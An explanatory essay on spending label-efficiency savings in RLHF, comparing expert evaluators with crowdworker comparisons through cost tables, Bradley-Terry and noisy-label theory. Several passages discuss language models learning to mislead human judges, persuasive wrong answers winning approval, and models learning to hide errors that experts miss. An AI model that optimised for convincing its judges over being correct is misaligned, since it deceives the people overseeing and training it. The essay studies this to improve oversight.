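# Expert evaluators or more crowdworker comparisons: how to spend savings on human preference labels

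## How human judgements train a model, and the proposal to buy better ones

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human choices. People compare a model's answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to build a second program that predicts which answer a person would pick, then train the language model to write answers that this program scores highly. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to turn GPT-3, which continues a piece of text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

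Human preference labels cost money, and new algorithms need far fewer of them. A developer could keep the savings, collect more labels from the same people, or pay subject experts to judge the answers. The benefit of using experts depends largely on how often they also approve convincing wrong answers.

### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair gives one preference label, a recorded human choice between two outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a network that predicts which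 output a judge would choose. Finally, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. People supplied no labels at this stage. The researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because too much training for high scores begins to favour answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

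The method worked well as judged by the contractors, who preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The reward model turns choices into scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives it in this form, where r is the score of an output:

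P(judge picks A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Say output A has a score of 1.5 and output B a score of 0.5. Then e^1.5 is about 4.48 and e^0.5 about 1.65, and the probability that the judge picks A is 4.48 / 6.13, or 73%. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, since only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of zero gives a coin toss. (The 73% is not far from life: Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.)

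Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, since the choices are known and the scores are not. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the network gives A a 73% chance of being picked, the scores hardly move when the judge picks A, but the push on them is nearly three times as strong when the judge picks B.

Suppose 80 out of 100 judges pick A. The difference in scores that fits best is the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39, whether the judges picked A because it was correct or because it read well despite being wrong. Either way, training rewards the language model for writing more like A. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what this one number combines: helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length and taste. It also reflects judges' habits, such as favouring long answers or answers that agree with what the user already believes.

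A preference label is therefore weaker evidence of truth than it may look. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Labels also depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when labelling training data, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations. To save money, they also had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor, so no one else's judgement could correct a mistake.

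### Who the judges are, and what "expert" means

Some labels come from crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through an online platform and aren't selected for knowledge of the subject. Others come from contractors whom the developer screens and trains. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 such contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They tested whether candidates could recognise sensitive content and whether their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, but didn't screen for knowledge of medicine or mathematics. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, roughly half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, over a third had a master's, and none had a doctorate. The researchers generally told contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, which is sensible but relies on contractors recognising the gaps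 in their knowledge.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that annotation platforms mix crowdworkers with domain experts, who cost more and are scarcer. According to Lambert, buyers have to book specialist labelling work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

The word "expert" is used loosely in this literature. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) expects labellers to have a qualified level of education and excellent English, but doesn't ask for knowledge of a particular subject. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write of "expert human subjects". Those who judged answers about long passages were 35 Upwork freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Those who judged programs were ten students of computer science or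 electronic engineering with experience in Python. The paper also uses "expert" for the evaluators who work without a time limit and whose combined verdict counts as the truth. Their authority may come partly from the extra time and the pooling of opinions.

Practice in the exact task seems the most relevant qualification for judging outputs, and a credential such as a degree is only indirect evidence of that practice. A cardiologist may never have checked a chatbot's advice on drug doses, and a programmer with no degree may have spent ten years finding bugs in other people's code. A developer would want to pay for expert evaluators who have both training and working practice in the subject of the output.

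Freedman and colleagues model expertise as making fewer mistakes. They multiply the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number, β, that is higher for more expert judges. If the true values of two outputs differ by 1, a judge with β = 0 chooses at random, a judge with β = 1 picks the better output 73% of the time, and a judge with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time.

This definition is useful for deciding whom to ask, but it is narrow. All the judges in the model value the same things, and anyone with β above zero picks the better output more often than not. The model therefore covers random errors, which differ from judge to judge and cancel out over many labels, but not systematic errors, which judges share. For example, it cannot represent a wrong answer so well written that most non-experts prefer it, and such answers are the main reason to want an expert.

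### A wrong answer that wins

In an invented example, a user asks a model whether the limit of a uniformly convergent sequence of smooth curves must also be smooth. (Uniform convergence means that the largest gap between the curves and their limit shrinks to zero.) In output A, the model answers yes and gives a page of proof with numbered steps and a couple of named theorems. Step six reads: "since the curves converge uniformly, so do their slopes". In output B, the model answers no and gives two lines about the curves √(x² + 1/n). These curves are smooth, but as n grows they converge to |x|, which has a sharp corner at zero.

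B is right. Curves can get arbitrarily close together without their slopes getting close, so step six is false and the proof fails. But a lay reader can judge by little except appearance, and A looks like mathematics while B looks like a non-answer. A mathematician remembers the corner at zero from undergraduate analysis and rejects the proof at step six.

Output A is a persuasive wrong output, an incorrect output with features that lead a judge to approve it. Whether an output is persuasive depends on the judge's bar, which is how convincing a wrong output must be before that judge approves it. The mathematician's bar is higher here than the lay reader's, but she may well approve the proof if the false step is in a lemma from a field she doesn't work in and she has only five minutes to check it.

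Such errors also occur without being planted. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's answer to a school problem: had a man walked at 14 km/h instead of 10 km/h, he would have gone 20 km further, so how far did he go? The model correctly reaches d + 20 = (7/5)d, but then writes (3/5)d = 20 instead of (2/5)d = 20 and gets 33.33 km instead of 50. The rest of the working is orderly, though the model's conclusion that none of the four options is correct is a clue to the mistake. Simple arithmetic confirms it. At 10 km/h the man would take three hours and twenty minutes to cover 33.33 km, and in that time at 14 km/h he would go only about 13 km further, not 20. Where a check like this is available, a careful non-expert can judge the answer without an expert.

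Wen and colleagues use the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as correct, to measure how easily judges are misled. A judge who accepts 40 wrong answers out of 100 has a rate of 40%. Someone who rejects everything has a rate of zero but is useless, so the number of right answers a judge accepts also matters. The rate depends on the outputs being judged as well as on the judge. Wen and colleagues found that their judges accepted more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before it.

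### The argument for buying experts

The case for spending the savings on experts has four steps:

1. New algorithms cut the number of preference labels that training needs.
2. The money saved can buy expert judgements.
3. Experts approve fewer wrong outputs than crowdworkers do.
4. So training against experts leaves less room for persuasion to replace correctness.

Support for (1) comes from work on label efficiency, which is how much a model improves per preference label. Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results a conventional method got with 200,000, though the labels came from a simulator fitted to real human feedback rather than from people. For outputs that have become too complex for people to compare, they suggest help from AI, such as having a person check a model's written reasons for preferring one answer, but they don't propose hiring experts.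 For (2), Lambert puts the cost of a smaller preference-data contract at about $500,000, so a large cut in labels would save a substantial amount. Whether that would be enough to hire experts depends on what they charge and whether any are available.

The dispute is over (3), and over the step from (3) to (4).

Experts would probably approve fewer wrong outputs than crowdworkers on the question about smooth curves. This advantage is less obvious when experts have the credential but lack practice, or get only three minutes per answer. They might also be quick to trust an answer that sounds like it came from a competent colleague. And when anyone can check an answer by putting the number back into the problem or running the program, an expert may catch few errors that a patient crowdworker would miss.

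Suppose (3) is true anyway, and that a crowdworker accepts 40% of wrong answers and an expert 10%. Suppose also that both accept 90% of right answers, and that the model is right half the time. Wrong answers then make up 31% of the answers the crowdworker accepts and 10% of those the expert accepts. On these invented numbers, (4) follows and the expert is very useful.

However, training also puts optimisation pressure on the judge, because it searches for outputs that the judge will approve. Suppose a model writes sixteen wrong answers to a question it cannot answer, and training reinforces any that the judge approves. If each verdict is independent of the others, the chance that at least one answer is approved is more than 99.9% with the crowdworker and 81% with the expert, so most of the expert's fourfold advantage is gone. Sixteen is a realistic number, since Asghari and colleagues draw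 that many responses for each prompt before they choose which pair to send for a label.

The assumption of independence underestimates the expert. If all sixteen answers share one flaw and she knows that flaw, she rejects all sixteen. So 81% is not a prediction, but it shows why a false positive rate measured on ordinary outputs is not enough to predict what happens once a model trains against the judge.

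Wen and colleagues distinguish between an output's correctness, a human judge's approval of it, and the reward model's estimate of that approval. Better judges bring approval closer to correctness, but they leave a further gap between approval and the estimate, and the language model still trains against the estimate. A reward model fitted to fewer labels may well estimate the judges' approval less accurately.

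The step from (3) to (4) therefore depends on whether giving correct answers is the easiest way to win an expert's approval. If it is, training will push the model towards correct answers. If hiding errors well is easier, the model will learn to make errors that experts miss, and crowdworkers are unlikely to catch those either.

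## How many labels the new algorithms save, and what the money buys

In offline RLHF, the conventional method, a developer collects all the labels before training starts. The developer spends much of the money on comparisons that teach the reward model very little. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative, and the two answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Either choice teaches the reward model at most something about wording. The labels also become outdated, because they describe the starting model's answers and the model writes differently after some training.

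The algorithm that Google DeepMind researchers published in March 2026 chooses which pairs to show the judge and updates the model as the labels come in.

### One batch, step by step

The researchers started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model that had been trained to imitate good answers, but not yet with RLHF. They used 200,000 training prompts, in batches of 64, on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science.

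The current model writes sixteen answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs, but the judge sees only one pair. To choose it, the researchers attached 100 small networks, called heads, to the reward model. Each head scores the answers separately. The heads start from different random settings, and one part of every head keeps its random values throughout, so their predictions become similar only where the labels have trained them to be. The algorithm uses each head's scores to predict which answer the judge will choose, and sends the judge the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

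Variance measures how much the heads disagree, not how close the two answers are in quality. If all 100 heads give answer A a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero because they agree that the answers are equally good, and a label would add little. If half of the heads give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the judge's choice will contradict half of them. For the remark about water, the algorithm chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral", two answers that differ in content.

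After the judge has made 64 choices, the algorithm updates the reward model and its heads, and then the language model. If the reward model gives answer Y a probability p of beating answer Y′, training pushes the language model towards Y with strength p − 1/2 and away from Y′ with the same strength. When p is 73%, for example, that strength is 0.23.

The algorithm also trains the language model on pairs that no judge has seen. For each prompt, it pairs the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of sixteen. It then does the same for 64 new prompts without any labels, using two pairs from each. So for every pair that a judge compares, the language model trains on three more that only the reward model has scored. This is presumably one reason the algorithm needs so few labels, but it also gives the reward model's mistakes more influence over what the language model learns.

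Models trained with earlier algorithms that updated continuously tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevent this with an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number ε added to every push, which becomes p − 1/2 + ε. With an illustrative ε of 0.02, the push towards Y in the example rises to 0.25 and the push away from Y′ falls to 0.21. This plausibly helps because making a good answer more likely tells the model what to write, while making a bad answer less likely leaves that open. After the update, the next 64 prompts go to a slightly better model.

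### What the tenfold result measures

The tenfold saving means reaching the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels (about 310 batches) instead of 200,000. The win rate is how often a judge would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's on 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

The number of labels saved depends on which method the new algorithm replaces. Asghari and colleagues also tested a method that collects new labels every 400 batches, and one that updates continuously but has no extra heads. Both did better than offline RLHF but worse than the full algorithm. A developer who already collects labels in rounds would therefore reduce the number of labels needed by less than a factor of ten.

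A tenfold saving in labels can also come from a small difference in quality. The researchers cite a 2024 paper by Hou and colleagues, which found that conventional RLHF improves little even with much more preference data. Conventional RLHF would therefore need a huge number of extra labels to match a modest lead in win rate.

The more serious limit is that a simulator stood in for human judges. It was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model. It scored both answers and then picked one at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiment included random error. But the experiment could not reveal systematic error, because the same simulator also measured the final win rates. If the simulator overrated confident, well-laid-out false proofs, the algorithm would have trained the model to write them, and the win rate would have risen. No expert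 took part at any stage, and the paper does not report how often the answers were correct.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch between win rate and quality. They trained small language models against several automatic judges and tested them on seven standard benchmarks of general ability. Against the weakest judge, the trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10%. Accuracy fell less with stronger judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro is far stronger than that weakest judge, so a drop this large seems unlikely in the DeepMind experiment, but a win rate alone can't rule out a smaller one.

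### Smaller savings, and one null result

Active preference learning, which means choosing comparisons by how informative they will be, predates the DeepMind algorithm. Asghari and colleagues report two- to fivefold gains in earlier work, which used a much narrower range of prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports results as good as or better than those of fixed data-collection methods, with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

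Researchers disagree about which pairs are worth labelling. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) favour near-ties. Many earlier methods choose the pairs with the widest range of uncertainty, but Zhao and Jun object that a wide range may not matter. If the difference in score between two answers lies somewhere between 1 and 3, the first answer is better whatever the exact value. A range of −0.2 to 0.3 is much narrower but leaves the winner unknown, so that pair should get the label. Melikidze and colleagues instead favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because they consider such pairs good for training the language model. Both could be right, since Zhao and Jun have a different goal, which is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

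An algorithm that seeks out near-ties sends judges the comparisons on which they are least reliable, which matters for the choice of judge. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge picks the better of two answers 88% of the time when their scores differ by 2, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.2. Telling the judge's choices from coin tosses with reasonable confidence takes about seven independent labels on the pair in the first case and about 400 in the second. A reward model needs fewer, because it also learns from similar pairs. Zhao and Jun's guarantee also assumes that every label follows one true set of scores, so it doesn't cover judges who are misled by persuasive wrong answers.

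The evidence is thin at the small scale that an expert budget might allow. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) used a tiny model of 70 million parameters and an automatic judge in place of people. With 1,400 labels, the paper's reward model predicted the judge's choices 59.7% of the time, against 56.1% for the standard method and 50% for guessing. With 3,500 labels, the figures for the two methods were 63.5% and 54.9%, but these came from a single run, and the standard method did slightly worse with more data, which suggests a good deal of noise.

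Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from selecting pairs rather than picking them at random, and selection made each round take about twenty times as long. Their method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in predicted score. They tried only this selection method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues say that the methods they tried without a reward model weren't competitive either, which may explain part of the difference in results. Both the selected and the random pairs used fresh answers from the current model, so Oh and colleagues' result doesn't count against fresh answers as a source of savings.

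The tenfold figure comes from one laboratory and one simulator. A two- to sixfold saving looks safer for planning, and a developer should test even that on its own data before hiring anyone.

### The price of a comparison by a non-expert

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a human comparison at between $0.10 and $0.70, and assumes $0.50 in a sample budget. Its judges took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. These aren't quite crowdworker prices, because the judges were a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, who worked unpaid. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar estimate of $0.67, calculated by applying Google Cloud's 2023 price list for labelling to the 304 words a judge has to read to compare two summaries.

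Labels cost less for tasks simpler than reading two long answers and choosing between them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), having crowdworkers label 5,000 online comments for hate speech cost $416, or about 8 cents per comment. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three people's labels on one example cost £0.41 in total.

The price per label can also understate the cost of usable labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers who decided whether "they" referred to one person or several cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers discarded unreliable participants' work but still had to pay for it, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75, which was more than the crowdworkers' initial price but less than their cost after the discarded work was counted.

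At $0.50 a label, 200,000 labels cost $100,000. If 20,000 labels give the same result, the developer can spend $10,000 and keep the rest, or spend the whole $100,000 and pay $5 a label. On the same budget, the developer can pay the old price times the saving, so a twofold saving allows $1 a label and a sixfold saving $3. A tenfold saving allows $1 to $7 a label across Liu and colleagues' range of prices. These sums leave out computing costs, which rise when a model writes sixteen answers for each prompt instead of two.

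### The price of an expert's label

*ProMedical* (2026) paid ten licensed physicians $4 per comparison, a rate it describes as competitive. They compared pairs of medical answers and checked each answer against a detailed list of criteria. Each comparison took about half an hour, so the pay was about $8 an hour, less than the £9 that *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* gives as the "good rate" for crowdworkers on Prolific, an online platform. Few developers could count on hiring doctors at that price. When two of the physicians disagreed, a third, more senior one decided, so some labels needed more than one expert's time.

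At the other extreme, *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists. At that rate, half an hour costs $250.

The cost per judgement in law falls in between. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and filled in 1,539 scoring sheets on the same kind of legal work. The researchers valued the time of lawyers at partner firms at $1,000 an hour and that of annotators from Snorkel AI, a data-labelling company, at $125, for a total of $48,500. That averages about $16 a judgement, though a comparison may well take less time than a scoring sheet.

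The price also depends on which expert provides the label. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) assumes, based on typical salaries, that a label from a senior researcher costs twice as much as one from a junior researcher with a doctorate, and a label from a medical doctor five times as much. If the junior researcher's label costs $5, the doctor's would cost $25.

The table shows what $100,000 would buy at these rates. For code and mathematics, the minutes and the $125 an hour, which is the lawyers' rate, are assumptions. The half hour for the oncologist, taken from *ProMedical*, is also an assumption.

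| Judge | Pay per hour | Minutes per label | Price per label | Labels for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained non-expert (Liu and colleagues) | – | – | $0.50 | 200,000 |
| Physician (*ProMedical*) | $8 | 30 | $4 | 25,000 |
| Oncologist (*Metric Match*) | $500 | 30 | $250 | 400 |
| Programmer, short program | $125 | 10 | $20.83 | 4,800 |
| Mathematician, one-page proof | $125 | 20 | $41.67 | 2,400 |

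Only the physicians at $8 an hour cost no more than $5 a label. Hiring the programmer would require a saving of about 42-fold, the mathematician 83-fold and the oncologist 500-fold. These multiples assume that the model learns as much from an expert's label as from a non-expert's. If it learns more from the expert's, a smaller saving is enough. How much smaller depends mainly on whether the non-experts' mistakes are random or systematic.

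Five dollars pays for 2 minutes and 24 seconds of work by an expert who earns $125 an hour. That might be enough time to judge the false proof about smooth curves, but not to check an unfamiliar proof line by line. A developer can therefore get expert labels down to $5 each by rushing the experts, but it loses much of the careful checking it was paying for.

Developers could also spend the savings on their existing annotators. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check preference data in different ways and trained a reward model on each set. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had written guidance for each pair, a search engine, and AI models to help them check facts and run code, it rose by 3.2 points. The experiment didn't include experts, so it can't show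 whether hiring them would be a better use of the money, but it suggests that a developer should try giving non-experts more time and better tools before paying forty times as much per label. That may not be enough for some pairs, because Liu and colleagues found prompts where people without specialist knowledge couldn't easily tell which answer was better.

### Why the thousandfold figure doesn't help a small budget

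Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels with their algorithm would match a billion with offline RLHF. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation and applies only to very large numbers of labels. If it applied to every budget, it would pay for all the experts in the table.

For each method, the researchers fitted a curve to the win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

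Here a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. The saving is the number of labels the conventional method needs to match the new algorithm's win rate at n labels, divided by n. The number needed is proportional to n^(b₁/b₂), where b₁ belongs to the new algorithm and b₂ to the conventional one, so the saving is proportional to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1). If b₁ is larger than b₂, the saving increases with every extra label.

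The two savings in the paper are enough to estimate how quickly. Going from 20,000 labels to a million multiplies the labels by 50 and the saving by 100, so the exponent is ln 100 / ln 50, or about 1.18. Running the same curve in both directions gives these rough figures:

| Labels with the new algorithm | Implied saving | Equivalent labels with offline RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | none | 2,800 |
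| 5,000 | 2-fold | 9,800 |
| 10,000 | 4.4-fold | 44,000 |
| 20,000 | 10-fold | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 66-fold | 6.6 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000-fold | 1 billion |

The top and bottom rows are the least reliable. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the conventional run, so a small error in either fitted curve would greatly change the final saving. The saving probably doesn't vanish at exactly 2,800 labels, since Cercola and colleagues found some benefit at 1,400, though with a different method and measure of success.

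Still, the direction is unfavorable for expert budgets. A budget of $100,000 buys 4,800 labels from programmers. With a saving of about 1.9-fold, those would be equivalent to roughly 9,000 conventional labels, which non-experts could supply for $4,500. Assuming a tenfold saving, let alone a thousandfold one, would badly overstate what the developer gets.

The thousandfold saving would make experts affordable only for someone prepared to spend $500 million, the price of a billion comparisons at $0.50 each. That is a thousand times the smaller preference-data contract that Lambert describes. The same sum would buy a million expert labels at $500 each. But at half an hour per label, they would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year.

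The new algorithm also makes non-experts' labels more useful, so the relative price is unchanged, and a programmer's label still costs as much as 42 comparisons by non-experts. A developer who is happy with the quality it got from 200,000 conventional labels now needs only 20,000 and can spend the savings on something else. One who wants the best model for $100,000 has to give up 200,000 efficiently used non-expert labels to get 4,800 from experts. On the projected curves that is a bad trade, but those curves measure only how well a model wins the approval of the judge who trained it. The only reason to buy the 4,800 expert labels is that programmers would reject wrong answers that non-experts would approve.

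## When many cheap labels can replace an expert, and when they cannot

Crowdworkers who are right only slightly more often than chance can still improve a reward model a lot, because a developer can buy so many of their labels. This works when their mistakes are random, but when they share the same mistakes, extra labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

### What a label is worth when mistakes are random

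Suppose a judge picks the better of two outputs with probability p. Over n comparisons, her right labels outnumber her wrong ones by about (2p − 1)n, and chance shifts that lead by roughly √n. The developer can learn something from the labels once the lead is clearly larger than the chance variation. The ratio of lead to variation is (2p − 1)√n, so if 2p − 1 halves, the developer needs four times as many labels to get the same ratio. The information in a label is therefore roughly proportional to (2p − 1)².

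The theory of learning from noisy labels contains the same square. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves a theorem by Angluin and Laird, who introduced this model of random noise in 1988. Imagine H candidate rules for telling good outputs from bad, one of them perfect, and labels that are each wrong with the same probability, 1 − p, which is below one half. A learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule has a true error rate below ε if the number of labels is at least

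m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε² (2p − 1)²)

With 1,000 rules, a target error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 3,300 labels from a judge who is right 90% of the time and 53,000 from one who is right 60% of the time. The better judge's labels would cost about $166,000 at $50 each, and the worse judge's about $26,500 at $0.50 each.

The proof also shows how a reward model can become more accurate than the people who trained it. A rule that is wrong on 5% of pairs disagrees with 41% of the labels from the 60% judge, and a rule that is wrong on 25% of pairs disagrees with 45%. Noise shrinks the gap between the two rules from 20 points to 4, but the better rule still disagrees with fewer labels. With the 90% judge the gap is 16 points, four times as wide, so detecting it takes a sixteenth as many labels.

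With a fixed $10,000, the developer can buy either 20,000 crowd labels at $0.50 each or 200 expert labels at $50 each. At the same accuracies, the crowd's labels carry 20,000 × 0.04 = 800 units of information and the experts' carry 200 × 0.64 = 128. Each expert label is worth 16 crowd labels but costs as much as 100. The crowd remains the better buy until its accuracy falls to 54%, when its labels also carry 128 units.

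Because the margin over guessing is squared, an expert who costs 100 times as much as a crowdworker is worth the price only if her margin is at least ten times as large. The table applies this rule to the expert prices worked out earlier, assuming that every expert is right 90% of the time and a crowd label costs $0.50.

| Expert | Price per label | Crowd accuracy at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | $4 | 64% |
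| Programmer | $20.83 | 56% |
| Mathematician | $41.67 | 54% |
| Oncologist | $250 | 52% |

The square is an approximation that slightly understates the value of labels from very accurate judges. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) measures the information in a label as (2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p)), in a proof that no learning method can reliably tell two candidate rules apart with too few labels. By that measure, an expert label is worth about 22 crowd labels instead of 16, and the break-even in the $10,000 example rises from 54% to just under 55%.

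Real crowds seem to be well above these break-even points. Freedman and colleagues report that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known RLHF projects. If two judges are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, those rates imply each is right 75% to 87% of the time.

A crowd's average accuracy can also understate how useful its labels are. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) measures a crowd's quality as the average of (2p − 1)² over its workers, where p is a worker's probability of answering correctly. If everyone is right 60% of the time, the quality is 0.04. If one worker in five is always right and the other four guess, average accuracy is still 60%, but the quality is 0.2, five times as high. To benefit, the developer has to identify the good workers. The paper's algorithm estimates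 who they are by comparing each worker's answers with other people's answers to the same questions, and gives more weight to workers who tend to agree with the rest.

Raising pay may not make a crowd more accurate. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason and Watts in which higher pay made workers answer faster but not better.

So if all mistakes were random, there would be little reason to hire an expert at $50 a label.

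### When more votes make the answer worse

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, assumes that voters decide independently and are each right with the same probability. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if that probability is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below.

| Number of votes | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
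|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 41 | 90% | 26% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 401 | over 99.9% | 2% |

In the good case, 41 crowdworkers at $0.50 each match the 90% expert for $20.50, less than half her price. This takes more votes than the 16 the rule of thumb suggests because a majority verdict ignores the size of the majority, counting 40 to 1 the same as 21 to 20. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares buying one label per example with first taking a majority vote on each, and finds that voting needs slightly more labels in total. This supports Ouyang and colleagues' decision to have most comparisons labelled only once, though Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated labels on the same items helped considerably.

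Persuasive wrong outputs can push judges' accuracy below 50%. Suppose 55 out of 100 lay readers prefer the false proof about smooth curves to the correct two-line answer. A single lay reader is then right 45% of the time, but a majority of 401 lay readers, at a cost of about $200, picks the false proof 98% of the time. One mathematician at $41.67 would almost certainly get it right, and no number of crowd labels can replace her, because adding more makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

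The rule of thumb doesn't detect this, because (2p − 1)² is 0.04 whether a judge is right 40% or 60% of the time. The 40% judge's labels contain as much information, and a developer who knew her accuracy could reverse them, but her accuracy can't be worked out from the labels alone. Karger and colleagues point out that if every true answer were reversed and every worker's accuracy changed from p to 1 − p, the recorded answers would look the same. Likewise, the disagreement of 23% to 37% fits judges who are right 13% to 25% of the time as well as it fits judges who are right 75% to 87% of the time. Crowds are surely not wrong that often across all prompts, but it is quite possible that they are for one type of question, and agreement between judges can't rule it out.

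Karger and colleagues therefore assume that, on average, workers are right more often than not. They suggest justifying this by defining the true answer as whatever most of the crowd would say. That is reasonable for one of their examples, deciding which pictures are suitable for children, but for judging a proof it ignores the possibility that most of the crowd is wrong.

The theory allows for some questions being much harder for judges than others, and even for an adversary choosing which labels to corrupt, provided that the chance of a corrupted label stays below one half on every question. Diochnos shows that learning in this adversarial case takes no more labels than learning with random noise at the same rate. Problems arise on questions that judges get wrong more than half the time, and an average can hide these. If a crowd is right 70% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 45%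 of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 67.5%, but collecting more labels will correct its mistakes on the nine-tenths while reinforcing them on the remaining tenth.

A small amount of bad data does more damage if someone can choose the examples as well as the labels. Diochnos, proving a version of a result by Kearns and Li, shows that in the worst case a learner cannot get its error rate below 5% if an adversary controls even 4.8% of the examples. The adversary picks a type of question that makes up 5% of the total and gives wrong answers to it as often as right answers appear in the honest data, so the learner cannot tell which are right. RLHF has no such adversary, but training changes which outputs the judges see. If it produces more of the outputs that mislead them, the effect could be similar.

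Accuracy also depends on how well the judge's knowledge fits the question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, model judges who are reliable in one area and poor outside it, and note that some comparisons fall outside everyone's area. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) likewise rates each task with the same squared formula it uses to rate each worker. A single figure such as "90% accurate" therefore describes an expert poorly, because she may be right 99% of the time in her own field and no better than a crowdworker in another. This is why some algorithms choose a judge for each question.

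Condorcet's other condition, that judges make errors independently, fails more often than the 50% condition. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand votes on one question carry about as much information as ten independent votes, by a standard formula from survey statistics.

When all the judges make the same mistake on one pair, it isn't always a problem for a reward model, which learns from thousands of pairs. If they all misread one badly worded answer, the model can learn little from it that applies elsewhere. The model repeats the mistake on other answers when the mistake is correlated with a feature it can recognise in them, such as length, confident phrasing or agreement with the user.

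Several recent papers argue that judges' mistakes often have this kind of pattern. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency leaned systematically in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether an output was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing evenly balanced noise should have changed fewer verdicts, mostly close ones. But people may have no settled opinion on value judgements like these, so the figure doesn't apply directly to judging whether a program works. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a judge's state during the work also distorts her labels. If tired judges skim, for example, and skimming favours tidy layout, a whole shift of tired judges will make the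 same mistake.

A developer who knew where the judges go wrong could do much better. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses feedback that is biased only in certain contexts, and shows that an algorithm can get close to the best behaviour if something flags those contexts and the algorithm concentrates its questions there. Those contexts are hard to find because the crowd's labels look the same whether or not they are biased. Finding them requires an outside source of truth, such as an expert or a test that settles the answer.

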